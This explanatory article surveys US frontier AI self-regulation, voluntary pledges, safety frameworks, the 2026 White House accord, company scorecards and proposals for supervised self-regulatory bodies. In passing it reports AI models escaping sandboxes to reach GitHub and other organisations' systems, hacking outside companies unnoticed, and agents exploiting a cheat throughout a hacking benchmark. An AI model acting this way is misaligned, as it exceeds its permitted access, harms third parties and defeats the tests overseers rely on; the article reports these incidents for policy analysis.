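# Voluntary self-regulation by AI labs and the baseline standards that might replace it

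## Frontier AI developers and the ways an industry can be regulated

Under voluntary self-regulation, the companies that build the most capable AI systems set, apply and change their own safety rules, and no outsider can penalize a breach. Most decisions about testing, disclosure and release in the United States are still made this way, although California and New York have passed laws that limit the practice. Critics and some of the companies themselves want to replace it with baseline standards, which are minimum duties that apply to every covered developer. Several proposals would have those standards written by a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates US securities brokers under government supervision.

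### Frontier models and their developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). Only a handful of models on the market had passed it by July 2026. Thomas concedes that the figure measures the scale of training and is a poor guide to what a model can do.

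The companies that train such models are frontier developers. The American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek and Z.ai publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Most of the leading American models run on servers that the developer controls, and customers use them over the internet. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

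### What a developer decides between training and release

Once a model is fully or nearly trained, the developer has to choose what to test. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It may be a set of questions whose answers experts grade, or a trial in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. The difference in performance between the two groups is called uplift. How best to measure it is still debated, and NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency, is taking public comments on a draft guide to such evaluations until 22 February 2027.

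Many developers publish a safety framework, in which they say in advance which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set level of capability. A developer might commit, for instance, to hold a model back until certain safeguards work. The developer writes the framework and can rewrite it unless a law prevents it.

AI companies often use a model internally well before they release it to the public. Engineers may use it for code and research while the release date is still undecided. Deploying a model internally is therefore a safety decision in its own right. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI ran an unreleased model in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from the wider internet. The model had instructions to post a result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding weaknesses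 in the sandbox, then used them to reach GitHub and post the result. OpenAI paused the deployment and built new safeguards. A rule that applied only at public release would have come too late to prevent this.

When a developer releases a model, it decides who gets access, which safeguards apply, and what to tell those users. It usually shares this information in a system card, a report published with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

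Auditors check whether a company did what its rules or the law require, whereas evaluators test the model itself. Google favours annual audits that would at first look mainly at whether a company had followed its own stated process, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). A company with a weak process could pass such an audit and still have a dangerous model.

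The US government does some testing of its own through a centre within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The president has since campaigned to rename AI itself "Super Intelligence", and NIST's page now lists the centre as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its evaluations concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Developers take part by voluntary agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI first signed agreements in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements provide for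 tests before public release but leave the release decision with the company.

### Four arrangements

Industries other than AI have tried most of the possible divisions of labour between companies and the state. Four of them matter here.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | Each developer, for itself | The developer, or an outsider it invites | Nobody outside the company | The developer |
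| Industry body without state backing | The body, for its members | The body, or auditors it approves | The body, at most by expelling a member | Usually the members |
| Supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) | The SRO, with a government agency's approval | The SRO's examiners | The SRO, subject to appeal; the agency can also step in | The industry, through compulsory charges |
| Direct government regulator | The agency, within limits set by statute | The agency's staff, or auditors it accepts | The agency or the courts | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees |

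Pure self-regulation can include considerable outside scrutiny. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies and President Trump signed an accord under which each company would work with an "independent external auditor" and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is still self-regulation because the commitments are voluntary and the White House announced no means of enforcing them, though Trump called it "morally binding".

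Individual companies can hand rule-writing to an industry body without state backing. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies are planning such a body and that its name is tentative. Companies join a body of this kind by contract, accept its rules and may leave, so expulsion hurts a company only if customers, insurers or investors care about membership.

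Membership in a supervised SRO is mandatory, so a company cannot escape the rules by leaving. The rules have the force of law. Private staff write and enforce them, but a government agency can direct or veto what the organization does. A member that loses a case can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Congress has used this model for securities and futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and, as Thomas notes, horse racing.

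A direct government regulator does the work of regulation itself, and New York will soon have one for frontier AI. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department can also enforce the law. Large developers will pay a share of its costs in administering their disclosure statements, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. Industry money can therefore fund direct regulators as well as SROs, but the two differ in who employs the people who write the rules.

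### One dangerous finding, four outcomes

Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing a new model. The developer's previous model gave people little useful help with a biological weapon. In an evaluation of the new one, volunteers without laboratory training produce noticeably better plans, and the filters block most requests for such help but not all.

Under pure self-regulation, the safety team reports its test results to the company's executives, and the company doesn't have to tell anyone outside. If its safety framework sets a threshold for biological capability, the company has promised to act once a model crosses it. But the executives decide whether a result crosses the threshold, and they can amend the framework. Only they or the board of directors can stop the model's release.

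An industry body would learn of the finding if its rules required members to report it. The plan for the Standards Authority covers the reporting of safety incidents, but an alarming test result might not count as an incident, since nothing has yet gone wrong. The plan also covers standards for testing before release, which are more likely to require such a report. If the body learns of the result and tells the developer to wait, the developer can comply, or it can resign its membership and release the model on schedule.

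A supervised SRO could stop the release if its rules made passing a test a condition of deployment. Thomas proposes such a rule, and would extend it to models that only the developer's own staff use. The SRO's examiners would then see the finding before internal deployment, perhaps months before the planned launch. If the developer disputed their view, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy, such as extra testing for a borderline model. A formal ruling would follow only if that failed, and could be appealed to the SRO's board, the supervising agency and a federal court. Google proposes a less strict supervised body, under which developers would certify their own compliance before releasing a significantly more capable model. Pielemeier and colleagues describe this as certification "rather than a discretionary government power to block". Having to certify the model despite its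 own test result would be a real deterrent, but the developer in the example would still make the first judgement.

A direct regulator has only the powers its statute gives it. Anthropic has called for a federal agency that could test frontier models itself and block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Such an agency would make the final decision about the biological result, unless a court overruled it. New York's law mainly requires developers to provide information. They must file a disclosure statement with the department and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Under a law of this kind, a government office can know about a danger but lack the power to block the model's release.

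In December 2026, the United States relies on a mixture of state law and voluntary arrangements. California's law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), was enacted in September 2025. It requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*, 2025). The framework must also explain how the company governs internal use, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The emergency office might well therefore receive an assessment that covered the biological finding, but under these duties the developer would not need the office's consent to release the model. CAISI might also know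 of the finding if the developer had signed an agreement and the tests had taken place. The White House has drawn up a further process for vetting models before release, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that it was voluntary and that the administration did not plan to publish the details.

The federal government has nonetheless stopped a frontier model, using powers meant for other purposes. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. Informal negotiations later ended the restriction. Thomas cites the episode as evidence that improvised control satisfies neither the developers nor the government. The shutdown also depended on Anthropic running the model on servers it could control. Had the company published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept working after it disabled its own service.

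### Three meanings of "baseline standards"

People who call for baseline standards may want quite different things, and the biological example helps to pull them apart.

A duty to disclose would require the developer to report its result, either publicly in a system card or confidentially to an agency. A developer that met this duty could still release the model. Most of SB 53 consists of disclosure duties.

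A duty to test would require a developer to run a biological evaluation of its model. Without that duty, a developer in a hurry might never learn what its model can do, and would have nothing to disclose. The duty could let the developer do the testing itself or require an outsider to do it, and it could apply before release or later. Even a requirement for outside testing before release is weaker than release approval, which bars a developer from releasing a model until an outside body agrees.

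Duties to answer for breaches impose consequences, such as a fine, a lawsuit or an order to withdraw the model, but only when a developer has broken some other duty. A developer that tested a model honestly, published the results and released it despite the risks they showed might have broken no rule, unless the law also set a limit on acceptable risk.

The companies' positions divide along these lines, though both OpenAI and Meta could say they support government involvement in testing. OpenAI wants every state law to require a public safety framework, incident reporting and independent audits. It also wants to build up CAISI as the government's main tester, but has not said whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. Meta rejects review before release and proposes that companies share partly trained models and technical staff with the government during training. Pielemeier and colleagues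 compared the companies' statements and found no mention of external audits in Meta's.

### Timeline

- **July and September 2023:** Fifteen companies make voluntary safety pledges to the White House, seven in July and eight in September, by the count in Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
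- **29 September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **27 March 2026:** New York's governor signs the final version of the RAISE Act.
- **5 May 2026:** CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **24 September 2026:** News breaks that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan their own standards body.
- **29 September 2026:** AI company leaders and President Trump sign the voluntary accord.
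- **December 2026:** The RAISE Act is weeks from taking effect.

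## What AI companies have promised and how far they have kept it

Much of the industry's self-regulation consists of public promises. A government often hosts the signing and may write the first draft, but the companies negotiate the wording and any of them can decline to sign.

How much a promise is worth depends largely on its wording. Outsiders can check whether a company published a document by a given date, but they can't easily check whether it gave "significant attention" to biological risks, as the first big set of pledges called for. Pledges that several companies sign together usually have no amendment procedure, so they stay on the record even as the companies gradually stop following them, whereas a company can change its own policy by issuing a new version. A company that breaks a promise may get bad publicity or lose staff and customers. A consumer-protection agency might act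 if the promise misled buyers, but the case would concern deception rather than safety.

### The 2023 pledges

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the eight commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts attack each major new model in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. They also agreed to share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on each significant new model, and research societal risks such as bias. They would also support AI that helps with problems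 such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are specific enough that a company could be shown to have broken them. The commitment to protect model weights, for instance, includes limiting access to people whose jobs require it and running a programme to detect insider threats. But almost any AI company would meet the eighth commitment in the ordinary course of business.

The scope clause is a bigger weakness. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the document lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the commitment covers every leading model since then, but if it means the day of release, it doesn't cover a new model that only equals a rival's best. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds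 that it was not a frontier model. The pledge didn't appoint anyone to decide whether a model was covered.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The Biden administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, but Congress never followed them with binding legislation.

The companies had agreed to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Days later, on 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Amazon and Meta later joined. The Forum publishes guidance on testing, supports safety research and gives its members a channel for warning each other about threats. It cannot fine a member or stop a release. The warnings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how candidly the companies use the channel.

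### Seoul and the safety frameworks

AI companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, arranged by the British and South Korean governments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company could reduce it. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

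Anthropic had published a framework of this kind in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. Google DeepMind published its own in the same week as the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around the time of the Paris deadline, and xAI posted a draft. So the deadline seems to have had some effect, at least on companies already under scrutiny.

The Seoul promise had less effect on some other companies. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, also signed it. More than a year after the deadline, it still had not published a framework, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades nine companies. The Institute also told Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework. These are clear breaches of a voluntary promise, and neither company faced a penalty.

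Most disputes are harder to settle. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short form of system card, some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The two sides disagreed partly over whether making an "experimental" version available to the public counts as a release, and the commitments' signatories had not appointed anyone to rule on that question.

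A company can also keep its Seoul promise to publish a framework without limiting its executives' freedom to deploy models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the company's leadership can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment against executives' wishes. It found no procedure at xAI that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment.

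The Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, and none withdrew its signature. They also once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

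California and the European Union now legally require some developers to have a framework, and the Future of Life Institute noticed that developers published fuller versions as compliance dates approached. New frameworks are therefore becoming harder to attribute to voluntary effort.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump on 29 September 2026. That summer, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

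The text takes up a single page before the signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. Each company is to have "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into systems.
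2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that any faults are fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord sets no penalties for breaking it, and its only reference to enforcement is the remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

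The accord requires less public reporting than the 2023 pledges, whose signatories promised to publish reports on their models. Under the accord's four layers, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the company is not required to publish their findings. But the 2023 document contained almost nothing about who inside a company should check that its safeguards worked, or who should be told when they failed.

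The accord had no dates until December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the White House published a timetable that the six companies had agreed with its AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee.

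These dates make the promise much easier to check, since the test is whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The timetable also lets a company hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor might be expected to apply, which the company writes itself.

Stan calls the pledges voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that any repercussions for missing one are unknown, so the two accounts differ less than their wording suggests.

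The signatories and their host disagreed about what they had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sided with Amodei. Trump doubted that outsiders could do much, telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad uses of AI, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which would normally pursue a company for a deceptive promise.

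Outside opinion was also split. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) judged the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

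The public can at least read the accord. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a vetting process that came out of an August meeting between the White House and many of the same companies. That process is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping the promises it made under it.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest and vaguest pledge is a set of ten principles that the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that convenes policy discussions, published at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the foundation ran confidential talks over the autumn.

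Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the Machina Carta's ten rules and notes that each comes with practical implications. The rules include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", that power "should not be unaccountable", and that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". One fairly concrete implication is that people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about their health, education, security or treatment by the courts. The Machina Carta has no penalties, and nobody is responsible for checking what the companies do.

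It is unclear which companies have committed to the principles. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers only to "participants" from those companies and Amazon who contributed to the work. It also states that the aim is not "to prescribe a regulatory system". The principles would therefore fail as baseline standards, though their sponsor never offered them as such. Their most likely use is in criticizing companies that later violate them.

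Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could no longer act as though they alone decided what happened.

### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scores all sixteen signatories against a detailed rubric drawn from the eight pledges of 2023, based on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

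A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The White House pledge committed companies to securing their weights but not to describing how, and a company has good reason not to publish details of its defences. Some of the low scorers, such as Palantir and Scale AI, were also not frontier model developers, so parts of the pledge hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. Their scores support that conclusion well, but are much weaker evidence that the companies broke their promises.

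The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers more than any single pledge. It uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in each area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute averaged the grades on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

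| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
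| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI systems far more capable than today's, and every company did badly on it.

The broad ranking is probably sound, since wide gaps separate the top three companies from Meta and Meta from the rest, but small changes mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the winter and summer editions, but its summer score was only 0.02 short of a C+. If the overall score is a plain average of seven reviewers' grades in six areas, raising about three of those 42 grades by one notch would have kept OpenAI at a C+. The Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

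A more serious objection is that scorecards reward companies more for what they publish than for what they do. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering may have given the reviewers more to credit. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The index's most awkward result is OpenAI's lead in risk assessment, where the company got credit for its broad set of evaluations and its use of outside testers. In September *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball relates that, according to company emails the newspaper saw, executives had pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Public documents would show that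 an evaluation was broad and well documented, but not that it was carried out in an unsafe environment.

The Future of Life Institute tries to address this by telling reviewers to grade the risk assessments a company has carried out, not the ones it has promised. Its indicators also include results on safety benchmarks and a new measure of how companies respond to serious incidents. But its staff and reviewers still work from outside the companies, and they learn of incidents only after someone discloses them.

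The Institute, which assigns the grades, also campaigns for tighter control of AI. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the Institute organised. Another is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. A company could reasonably refuse to sign the statement and still run a careful laboratory. These two indicators cannot explain an F, but they mix agreement with the Institute into a measure of safety practice.

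### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework from a frontier developer. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the containment levels used in biology laboratories, and attached safeguards to each one against theft of the model weights or against users getting dangerous help. The central promise was that if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, Anthropic would pause training or hold back release until the matching safeguards were in place.

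The policy affected what the company shipped. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But the promise to pause was never quite absolute. Later versions allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without comparable safeguards, as long as Anthropic was open about the risk this created.

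Version 3.0, published in February 2026, went much further. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the most demanding safeguards into the second group. It also dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic would now consider a delay mainly when it believed that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports every few months, some with outside review. The roadmap's goals were targets that the company reserved the right to change.

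Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also said the tests had proved less decisive than expected, because a model could be too capable for anyone to call it safe and yet show no clear evidence of danger. Some of the highest safeguards, such as protecting model weights against the best-resourced governments, were probably impossible for any company without state help. Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, but by 2026 that had happened only in part.

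These problems are real, and the second is hard to argue with, because a rule with a sharp threshold works poorly when the measurements are imprecise. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told *Time* that he found the change understandable. But he worried that without sharp thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without anyone raising the alarm at any one moment.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher. They called the industry's retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost", and the Institute urged Anthropic to reverse it. A promise to stop matters only when stopping is hard, which is when rivals are close behind and the evidence is disputed. Version 3.0 removes the obligation to stop in roughly those conditions. It also leaves Anthropic to judge whether it is in the lead and whether the risk is significant.

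Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that they would support a slowdown or pause in frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said much the same. Their conditions were that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify. None of the three offered to pause first, and the Future of Life Institute points out that their proposals do not settle what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Although the Institute's panel criticized version 3.0, it still gave Anthropic the highest grade for safety frameworks of the nine companies.

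## The arguments for and against leaving developers to govern themselves

Both sides of the debate over self-regulation can cite Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause. Defenders can call it a sensible correction that would have taken longer under a statute. Critics can answer that the company dropped its most important safety rule just as the rule was becoming burdensome.

Almost everyone in the dispute wants some rules. The Cato Institute generally opposes regulation, but even there, Londono (2026) thought in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it replaced the patchwork of state laws. The dispute is mainly over who should write the rules and whether anyone outside the company should be able to enforce them.

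### What defenders of self-regulation argue

The Trump administration is the most powerful defender of self-regulation. It has repeatedly said that it doesn't want to license AI models, as Kahn notes, and the president opposes federal legislation. According to Duball, Trump praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" at the signing of the September accord and called their models "very complex".

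One argument for self-regulation is that AI systems are complex and their developers know them best. A developer has the training records, the unreleased model and the engineers who built it. An inspector without any of these may ask the wrong questions or misread the answers.

Developers' knowledge of their own models is a good reason to involve them in designing tests, but a weaker reason to let them judge the results, because outsiders can learn a lot once they have access. Developers can also know less than the argument assumes. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that when OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026, OpenAI's employees did not notice for several days.

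Defenders also point out that a company can rewrite its safety policy in a week, whereas Congress may take years to pass a law and longer to amend it. Duball writes that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. But a company can also weaken its policy in a week. And a statute can impose a duty to test and leave the choice of tests to an agency or an SRO, which can update them without new legislation.

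A related worry is that early rules would lock in bad tests. Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, would limit new governance to clear market failures and to cases where uncertainty about the rules is holding back important development. An incident in July 2026 lends this caution some support. OpenAI was running its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In under four hours, the agents found a cheat that worked throughout the test, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A law naming ExploitGym as the official test in June would have been out of date by mid-July.

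The obvious reply is to avoid naming a test in the law. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed another solution, in which developers would at first submit models voluntarily and submission would become compulsory once the evaluations had proved effective. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety nonprofit LawZero, saw the practical case for starting this way but criticized the proposal for being voluntary. Kahn quotes him as saying that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules. The White House pledges of 2023 were also supposed to be a first step. Without a date or a measure of success, the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan could last indefinitely.

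Meta's Mark Zuckerberg puts the argument about China most bluntly. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, he thinks the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". The lead is narrow. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic much sooner than many people had expected.

Kimi K3 supports Zuckerberg's case, because a narrow lead makes each month matter more. But the gap narrowed while American developers faced no federal review before release. Kahn also mentions speculation that Moonshot trained its model partly on the outputs of American ones. If so, early release also works against the American lead, because it gives rivals something to copy. A rule on distribution in the United States would bind Chinese companies that wanted American customers, but it would not cover a model that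 a foreign government built for its own use.

Koonin makes a more careful version of the China argument in a Hoover Institution paper. Koonin argues that governments can plausibly enforce rules on how people use AI, but that rules on its development are much harder to enforce because the knowledge is public, computing power is for sale, and no single country can decide what capabilities exist. Koonin also names self-interest and the difficulty of verification as hard limits on any regime. Both limits apply to voluntary promises too, so they count against overconfident regulation more than in favour of self-regulation.

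Defenders also argue that the market already disciplines developers. A company that ships a dangerous product can lose customers, staff and investors, and its victims can sue. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market flotation warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", which suggests the company takes the risk seriously. Public promises add some legal exposure too. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* pointed out that the testing records companies had promised to create could become evidence in a Federal Trade Commission case over deceptive practices.

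Customers and lawsuits mostly discipline developers after the harm is done. Customers can rarely see how long a company tested a model. A victim must find out who caused the damage and prove it, and the losses from a large enough disaster could exceed what the company can pay. The threat of a lawsuit probably does more to prevent ordinary harms, which are frequent and traceable, than to prevent the rare catastrophic ones that most frontier safety rules address.

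Londono (2026), one of the libertarian writers, warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten constitutionally protected expression. That is a fair concern, but leaving developers to govern themselves doesn't address it, because the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable Fable 5 without any statute on frontier AI. A law that set out when officials could act and gave companies a right of appeal might constrain the government better than having no law.

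Huddleston (2026), also writing for Cato, argued more broadly in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that society has found ways to balance the risks of technology without shutting down innovation. But some of those ways were safety regulations, and most proposals for baseline standards would let development continue.

### What critics argue

Developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own models. The executives who decide whether a test result is alarming also answer for revenue and release dates. Even honest people tend to favour the interpretation that lets them go ahead when evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in AI evaluations. An outside evaluator has less reason to do so, unless the developer chooses and pays them.

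Competition makes the conflict worse. Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for the next round of training. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. The argument applies even to a company whose leaders would all prefer to go slower.

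Some of the people at risk from AI are neither developers nor their customers. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, the patients are harmed even if they never used the model. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* warned of a "race to the bottom" in which some companies cut corners for profit and the rest of society suffers the harm from their unsafe products. It proposed an enforceable agreement on safety standards that applied equally to everyone. Harm to third parties is the standard economic case for regulation, and it would satisfy Frazier's requirement of a clear market failure if the risks are as large as the developers themselves say.

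Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, puts more weight on democratic authority. "Power does not regulate itself," he wrote in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework*, a criticism of the Trump administration's policy. For Wheeler, the issue is whether AI's rules will come from the people who hold the power or from institutions that answer to the public. Brookings' *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* applies the same objection to the September accord, which leaves companies to define their own oversight. Google, Amazon and Meta donate to Brookings, so Wheeler's position is not the one its donors would most favor.

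Wheeler's argument would hold even if every developer were competent and sincere, because a well-run company could still make choices about risk that the public would reject. The reply is that elected governments are free to legislate, and the US government has so far declined to. This is only a partial answer, since the same companies lobby the government over whether to legislate.

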